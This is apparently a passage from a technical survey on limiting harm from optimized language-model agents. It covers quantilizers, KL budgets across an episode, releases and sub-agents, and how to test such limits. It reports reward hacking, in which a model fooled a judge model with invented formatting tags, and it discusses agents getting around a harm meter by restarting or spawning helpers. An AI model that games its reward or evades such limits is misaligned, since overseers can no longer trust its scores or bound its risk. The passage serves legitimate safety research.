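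Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained with several limits at once and gave each limit its own learned penalty weight. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their scores by the spread within the group. They found that the usual approach, which adds up the reward and the weighted costs before this division, distorts the penalty weights. Raising one weight changes the spread, which alters the effective weight of every other signal. Scaling each signal separately avoids this.

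They tested the method on a driving model with 3 billion parameters, setting a target of 99% for three rules. The table gives results on difficult real scenes.

| | Before training | Best fixed weights | Learned prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Stays in the drivable area | 78.9% | 76.5% | 92.8% |
| Drives in the right direction | 97.8% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
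| Progress along the route | 83.6% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Agents trained with fixed penalty weights made more progress by breaking the rules more often. Learned penalty weights improved compliance with all three rules, but compliance didn't reach 99% for any of them, and it fell to between 83% and 90% in harder synthetic scenes.

Results in medicine were much weaker. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated clinic in which a model questions patients, orders tests, and either treats them or refers them to a specialist. A model with 7 billion parameters missed 180 of the 201 test patients who needed a referral. It missed 168 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 165 after constrained training, a difference too small to credit to the constraint. Chen and colleagues had capped the safety penalty at 6 to keep training stable, which may partly explain the weak result,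 because a large enough reward can outweigh a capped penalty. The delivery robot, for instance, would take every shortcut at any penalty below 20.

Agents do better at staying within limits on resources. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on office-style coding tasks. At every turn, they told the models how many steps, tool calls or tokens remained. Before training, the models solved 19% and 37% of tasks, respectively, within a budget of 36 steps. Training with penalties for exceeding the budget improved both their success and their compliance, including at budgets not used in training. The researchers set a separate penalty for each budget, because under a pooled limit an agent can exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying well under generous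 ones.

No method complied perfectly, and stricter penalties reduced capability. A reward of −1 for any overspending generally gave the best compliance, but it left the agent an average of 6.0 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points when overspending earned zero reward. Training worked better when agents could overspend and finish than when the program cut them off at the limit. Letting agents exceed the limit during training is harmless when the limit is on tokens in a sandbox, but unacceptable when it is on medical errors with real patients.

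Two other studies measured violations directly. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two agents that each controlled half the joints of a simulated four-legged robot started with zero cost, exceeded their limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps of training, and then returned under it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) covers agents that choose how long to wait between control updates. With learned penalties, the final models had violations in 43% of cases for a pendulum and 59% for a quadrotor drone, against a target of 1%. A separate safety program that overrode the agent whenever it predicted a violation brought the rate to zero. Such an override needs a reliable prediction of the harm, which is easier to make for a pendulum than for a conversation.

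### Combining a named limit with a divergence budget

A designer can use both protections, capping the harms on the list directly and limiting the likelihood ratio to cover the rest. For whole plans, the problem is to

maximize E_Q[U] subject to E_Q[c] ≤ d and Q(π) ≤ b(π)/q for every plan π.

Q(π) and b(π) are the probabilities that the agent and the base policy choose plan π, and c(π) is the plan's expected named cost. The solution is still a quantilizer, but it ranks plans by U − λc instead of U. The designer raises λ until the average named cost is at most d, and the agent may have to randomize among plans that tie at the cutoff. Any harm not on the list still has an expected cost of at most κ/q.

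In the six-check example, a limit of zero on skipping all six barely changes the 0.1-quantilizer. It still skips 2.2 checks on average, and it skips both the second and the fifth in 9% of episodes. Quantilizing gives up the large gain that the limit alone would allow, but it also protects against harms that nobody listed.

Unlike a divergence budget, a named limit can also make the agent safer than the people it imitates. If clerks send a customer's data to the wrong address in 1% of episodes, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so in up to 10%. A named limit can reduce that to 0.1%, or to zero. The limit and the budget conflict only if the base policy offers too few safe plans. With q = 0.1, a limit of zero is achievable as long as at least 10% of the base policy's plans carry no risk of the named harm, and with q = 0.9, at least 90% must carry none.

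Language-model training often combines the two in a weaker form. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective of Safe RLHF as the expected reward minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit on expected cost. For a given multiplier λ on the cost, the best policy is the usual exponential reweighting under a KL limit, with reward minus λ times cost (r − λc) as the score. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains models toward this form without separate reward and cost models. The cost term restrains the harms it names. If an unnamed harm raises the reward, its probability still grows exponentially, and only the KL term restrains it. KL limits are weak protection against rare disasters.

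## Applying the limits to language-model agents and checking them

Most of the examples so far had between six and a few hundred steps. A language-model agent makes a choice with every token it writes, so it can make far more choices in one task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical lengths of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, where a turn is one complete message or tool call. In one software-repair setup, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

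### Choosing the base policy

A finished agent is usually the last in a chain of models, several of which could serve as the base policy. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes such a chain in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

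A pretrained model imitates everyone who wrote its training text, including careless and malicious people. It also rarely finishes a long task with tools, so a quantilizer built on it would need a tiny q. An instruction-tuned model finishes far more tasks. But if its developer trained it on human ratings, that training has pushed it toward a proxy utility, and κ includes any flaws it learned to exploit. The last released model has the longest record of real use, but its behavior is usually furthest from what people did.

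For most designers, the best baseline is probably the model just before reinforcement learning on the task. That model knows the tools and has not yet been trained to raise its score on the task. But Cohen and colleagues proved that imitators can behave in ways no demonstrator would after an unprecedented event, and this model shares that weakness.

The base policy also includes a system prompt, a set of tools and sampling settings. If its sampler discards the least likely tokens at each step, as many do, those tokens have probability zero, and an agent that writes one has an infinite likelihood ratio. The designer can avoid this by defining the base policy without the cutoff and estimating κ for that version.

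### Replacing the base policy

Suppose a developer quantilizes with q = 0.1, trains a new model to act that way, and makes it the base policy for the next release. The best tenth of the best tenth is the best hundredth, so the second release can cause a harm up to 100 times as often as the original base policy. After six releases the factor can reach a million, even though each release stays within a factor of 10 of the one before.

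The growth is also hard to notice. If the original risk is one in a million, it can be one in 100,000 after the first release, one in 10,000 after the second, and one in a thousand after the third. A few thousand test runs would probably show nothing until the third release.

Optimization under a KL penalty also compounds over repeated rounds. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(reward/β), and if the next round uses that policy as its reference, it multiplies by the same factor again. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive that i rounds have the same optimum as one round against the original model with the penalty weakened to β/i. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reaches a similar equivalence.

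If rewards follow a normal distribution, the KL divergence from the original model therefore grows with the square of the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Largest likelihood ratio if each round allows 10 | KL from the original if each round uses 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 |

A developer who logs only the KL divergence of each round would add up ten readings of 0.1 nats and get 1 nat, when the true figure is 10 nats.

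Clipping, which discourages large changes to a token's probability in one update, doesn't prevent this either. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that clipping imposes no hard global limit.

The simplest protection is to keep a frozen copy of the original base policy and measure every release against it. If six releases share a budget of 2.3 nats, each gets 0.38 nats, or a factor of 1.47. Alternatively, the developer can adopt the new release as the base policy and estimate its κ again, in which case the bound holds relative to the new κ. This works for harms common enough to count, but the estimate will miss a harm's rise from one in a million to one in 100,000.

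### Tokens, turns and actions

For an agent that writes text, only the tokens it wrote add to a run's log-ratio. The designer gets the base policy's probability for each of these tokens by running the base model over the same transcript. The probabilities of text returned by tools, files and users cancel, as the environment's terms always do.

Limiting the whole run to a factor of 10 allows 2.3 nats, or 0.000023 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. A cap of 0.001 nats per token would allow 100 nats over the same run, a factor of about 10^43, even though no single token could become more than about 0.1% more likely. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, make the same conversion for a single turn, multiplying the KL cap on each token by the number of tokens in the turn. If the software-repair agents divided 2.3 nats equally among 64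 turns, each turn would get 0.036 nats, enough to make a message or command 3.7% more likely.

Ordinary training moves a model much further than that. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) at first kept only the training runs whose average log-ratio per token, measured against the slightly older model that produced them, was within about 0.001. The filter rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. A budget of 2.3 nats over 100,000 tokens is more than 40 times tighter per token.

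Numerical errors are also a problem at this scale. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. In models that route each token to a few of many expert subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used. In the paper's example, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The difference is 6.8 nats, about three times the whole budget, with no change in behavior. Even random errors of 0.01 nats per token add up to about 3 nats over 100,000 tokens. The designer should therefore store each token's probability when the agent samples it, and compute the base policy's probabilities with the same software.

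Even exact log-ratios can overstate how much the agent's behavior has changed, because many token sequences amount to the same action. Suppose that at some point in a task the base policy always runs the test suite, but words the command and the remark before it in 50 equally likely ways. An agent that also runs the tests but always uses the same one of those wordings has a likelihood ratio of 50. This uses 3.9 nats, well over the whole budget, although the agent takes the same action as the base policy.

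The chain rule separates the two kinds of change. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* applies it to responses grouped by class:

KL(text) = KL(actions) + average KL of the wording within each action.

In the test-suite example the first term is zero and the second is 3.9. A limit on the text is still safe, because grouping outputs can never raise the largest likelihood ratio, but it wastes the budget on style. A limit on actions alone would allow more useful selection. However, like any grouping of actions, it would miss harms that depend on differences within a group, such as an email whose wording misleads a customer.

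Selecting among drafts avoids most of these difficulties. At a chosen turn, the agent samples n complete turns from the base policy, including any reasoning, scores them and carries out the best. No turn becomes more than n times as likely, whatever its length, and the designer doesn't need to compute token probabilities. Unused drafts do no harm because a tool call has no effect until the agent carries it out. A limit of a factor of 10 for the whole run allows one choice among ten drafts, or three choices between two (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), with the agent following the base policy at all other turns. The running meter described earlier then only has to count drafts.

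So a designer who uses drafts gets an exact limit but can select at very few turns. The agent improves only as much as those few choices allow, so it is important to place them well, for example when the agent chooses an overall approach or just before it runs an irreversible command.

### Where an episode begins and ends

The limit covers one episode, so an agent that can start a new episode also gets a new budget. Agent software often creates new contexts. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an agent that summarizes its work when its context fills up and continues from the summary, which can happen several times on hard tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that one coding session often becomes several training samples, because the software compacts the context, hands work to sub-agents or rewrites the request. If the budget reset with each sample, a session that splits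 into eight would get 18 nats in total, a factor of 10^8.

The meter should carry over from one context to the next throughout a task. After the agent summarizes its context, the base policy's probabilities have to come from the same shortened context that the agent saw. Because the agent writes the summary, it also counts toward the budget.

Whether separate runs need a shared budget depends on how their harms combine. Suppose five copies of an agent each look after one backup of the same database. The base policy deletes its backup as clutter in 1% of runs. Each copy's likelihood ratio is capped at 10, so the copy deletes its backup in at most 10% of runs.

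| Harm | Five copies of the base policy | Five agents with separate limits | Five agents sharing 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of backups lost | 0.05 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.08 |
| Chance of losing all five | 1 in 10 billion | at most 1 in 100,000 | at most 1 in a billion |

Separate limits are enough if each lost backup is a separate nuisance, because the harms add up. But if the harm is losing the data for good, the separate limits multiply to a factor of 100,000. A shared budget of 2.3 nats keeps that factor at 10, but leaves each copy a factor of only 1.58.

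The table assumes that the five copies act independently under the base policy, which is doubtful for copies of one model. They share weights and often instructions, so they tend to make mistakes in the same situations. The designer should estimate κ from groups of copies working together, since single runs would not reveal joint failures.

Other ways of extending an agent's work raise the same question.

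- **Restarts.** If a user runs a task five times and keeps the best result, the kept run can be five times as harmful on average as one run, so a limit of 10κ becomes 50κ. The runs that the user discards may do harm as well.
- **Persistent memory.** In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), agents keep a workspace of files while the software replaces their context. Notes in such a workspace can link sessions into one long plan. If 30 daily sessions with 2.3 nats each share a memory, the combined factor can reach 10^30.
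- **Delegated work.** A helper counts as part of the environment only if it would act identically whichever policy asked. An unmodified model with fixed instructions qualifies, though the request that the agent writes to it still counts. A helper that is itself selecting for high scores does not, and 40 such helpers with their own limits of 10 allow a factor of 10^40. They should draw on the parent's meter.
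- **Edited prompts.** If the designer gives the agent and the base policy the same new system prompt, every likelihood ratio stays at 1 even if both now behave very differently. The comparison has to use the base policy with its original prompt.

Wahi argues that limiting the length of a prompt edit does not limit its effect, because a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially. In one production system, an automated prompt edit raised the share of answers that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. A designer can bound this kind of optimization by having people write the candidate prompts. If an optimizer then picks the best of 20, no behavior becomes more than 20 times as likely as it would be with a prompt drawn at random from the 20.

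Even an agent without a memory file affects its later sessions, since tomorrow's session starts from the code it changed today. But treating all future work as one episode would leave almost no selection. A workable rule is to share one budget among runs that could contribute to the same serious harm. Human review between sessions doesn't refill that budget, but it can reduce κ, because a reviewer who catches the agent's mistakes would also catch the base policy's.

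### Why test runs can't confirm a small risk

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes and the agent has a limit of 10, so its risk should be at most one in 100,000. A designer who runs 3,000 tests would see no disaster 97% of the time if the limit works, but would also see none 5% of the time if the limit had failed and the risk were one in a thousand. Three thousand clean runs therefore rule out only risks above about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, or 39 billion tokens at 131,000 tokens per run.

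In principle, the base policy's runs can be used to estimate a new agent's expected cost without running that agent, by weighting the cost of each run by its likelihood ratio. But a few runs with very large ratios dominate the average, as they do in estimates of chi-squared. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution and the agent's KL divergence is 2.3 nats, 3,000 reweighted runs carry about as much information as 30 ordinary ones. At 10 nats they are useless. With a hard cap of 10 on the ratio, they carry at least as much information as 300 ordinary runs, which is another advantage of a hard cap. Even then, the estimate misses any disaster that never happened in the base policy's runs.

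The same noise affects researchers who train models. Hu and colleagues avoid multiplying ratios over a long run because the variance can become too high. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an average log-ratio per token for the same reason in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

Estimates of KL divergence can also fail when the agent is far from the reference model, which is when the designer needs them most. Many training programs use the estimator (r − 1) − ln r, where r is the reference model's probability of a sampled output divided by the agent's. This estimator is steady when the two models are close, but as they move apart, an occasional output that is thousands of times more likely under the reference model can change the average sharply. Cursor's researchers switched to −ln r for this reason. Even a reliable low estimate doesn't prove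 the agent is safe, because an average can hide a large departure in a rare situation. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds for single tokens.

If the designer can identify a situation the agent passes through on the way to the disaster, testing takes fewer runs. Suppose the agent reaches that situation in 1% of runs and causes the disaster in one of every thousand visits. The 3,000 ordinary runs should contain about 30 visits, enough for a rough estimate of how often the agent reaches the situation. Another 10,000 runs started from the situation should contain about 10 disasters, enough for a rough estimate of how often a visit ends in disaster. Each of these later runs must start from a full copy of the environment. Zhang warns that feeding an earlier transcript back into the model does not restore files, databases or the program's hidden state, and recommends repeating identical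 restarts to measure how much they vary.

### What a designer can check

The κ/q guarantee depends on a cap, an estimate of κ and a correct count of what belongs to an episode. Each is easier to check than the agent's final risk.

Because the cap is a property of the software, a second program can recompute the meter from the stored probabilities, or count the drafts, to confirm that no run exceeded B. Engineers can also test the limiter on tiny tasks, such as the one with six safety checks, where a program can list every possible trajectory and find the largest ratio exactly. The tests should include runs in which the agent tries to get around the meter by summarizing, restarting or starting helpers.

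To estimate κ, the designer needs a long record of the base policy. If a model has completed a million sessions without a certain kind of accident, its risk of that accident is below about three in a million per session, at 95% confidence, and the risk for a 0.1-quantilizer built on it is below about three in 100,000. These bounds hold only if someone would have noticed the accident and the new tasks resemble the old ones. The need for a long record is a strong argument for choosing a base policy that many people have already used, but the designer has to weigh it against the drift that successive releases bring.

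A designer can test the accounting with a planted event. The designer picks something harmless that the base policy does in 1% of runs, such as writing a certain file, and adds a bonus for it to the score. If q is 0.1, the agent should do it in at most 10% of runs. At that ceiling, 3,000 runs would produce about 300 events, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 400 would show that the limiter is broken. The designer can repeat the test at several values of q and with tasks of 10, 50 and 200 turns. Under a true episode limit with q = 0.1, the ceiling stays at 10% for every task length. If the rate rises above 10% on longer tasks, the software is probably granting a new budget partway through. An event that requires the agent to act in two separate sessions can test whether the meter keeps its running total after a restart.

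Running the same tests without the planted event shows how well the agent performs at each setting of q. If it performs only slightly better at q = 0.1 than at q = 1, the designer has little reason to accept ten times the risk.

None of these checks can detect a base policy that behaves well throughout its record and badly in a new kind of situation.

### What current training recipes do

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly use distance from a reference model to keep learning stable, and they have been moving away from a fixed reference. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, originally penalized KL divergence from a reference such as the fine-tuned starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some later variants measure the divergence from the current policy instead.

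Other recipes weaken the penalty or drop it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sets the penalty's weight to zero. Zou and colleagues define a penalty on the KL divergence of an agent's whole run from a frozen reference, the soft version of an episode limit, but also set its weight to zero.

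The usual complaint about a fixed reference is that it stalls training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective after a few hundred steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a very small KL penalty, weighted at 0.0001, and resets the reference to a recent version of the model whenever progress stops or reverses. Over eight successive runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

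In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why resetting the reference model helps. They construct a task in which the starting model gives the best answer about once in six tries. Basic reinforcement learning at first makes that answer extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. Penalizing departures from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-perfect final model is too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare during training. Frequent resets allow a strong penalty in each round. Huang and colleagues also show that some popular methods, including those behind the Kimi models, reset the reference implicitly.

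For a designer who wants to bound harm, such resets tighten the limit on each round but remove the limit on the total. A fixed base policy need not perform badly in theory, though. Huang and colleagues note that if you choose the best of N samples from the starting model, the probability of missing the best answer is at most the average number of tries the model needs to produce it, divided by N. If the model needs six tries on average, best-of-60 succeeds at least 90% of the time, and it makes no answer more than 60 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The stalling comes from the training procedure. However, their analysis covers single answers, and a model's chance of completing a long agent task in one attempt may be far lower than one in six.

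Ackermann and colleagues measured how the penalty affects reward hacking. They trained small models on school mathematics problems, with either a rule that checks the answer or another language model as the judge. They also tested gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model sharply change the reward. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

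| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With a reliable rule, the KL penalty made training slightly or clearly worse. With a judge that the model could fool, the larger model fell to 1.9% without the penalty because it learned to satisfy the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented this. Gradient regularization did best in all four cases, but it doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point, so it gives no bound on hidden harm. In a separate test on summaries, resetting the reference raised a model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no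 weakening of a fixed penalty matched that. Resets are therefore equivalent to a weaker penalty at the ideal optimum, but not in what training reaches.

*FlashREINFORCE* comes closest to judging an episode as a whole. It compares the current model's probability for each token with that of the model that produced the episode, averages a KL-like measure over the episode, and discards the episode from training if the average exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.05 and used 0.001 to 0.01 in their main experiments. Accuracy leveled off after about 4,000 updates without the filter but kept improving with it. However, the comparison is with a model only a few updates old, an average allows more total drift in longer episodes, and discarding training data does not restrict what the finished agent can do.

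None of these recipes was tested with a hard limit on a whole run's divergence from a fixed base policy. Cohen and colleagues did set a KL budget for a whole episode when they trained the silent teacher, but their episodes were 256 tokens long. The average software-repair run in Zhang's example is about 500 times as long.
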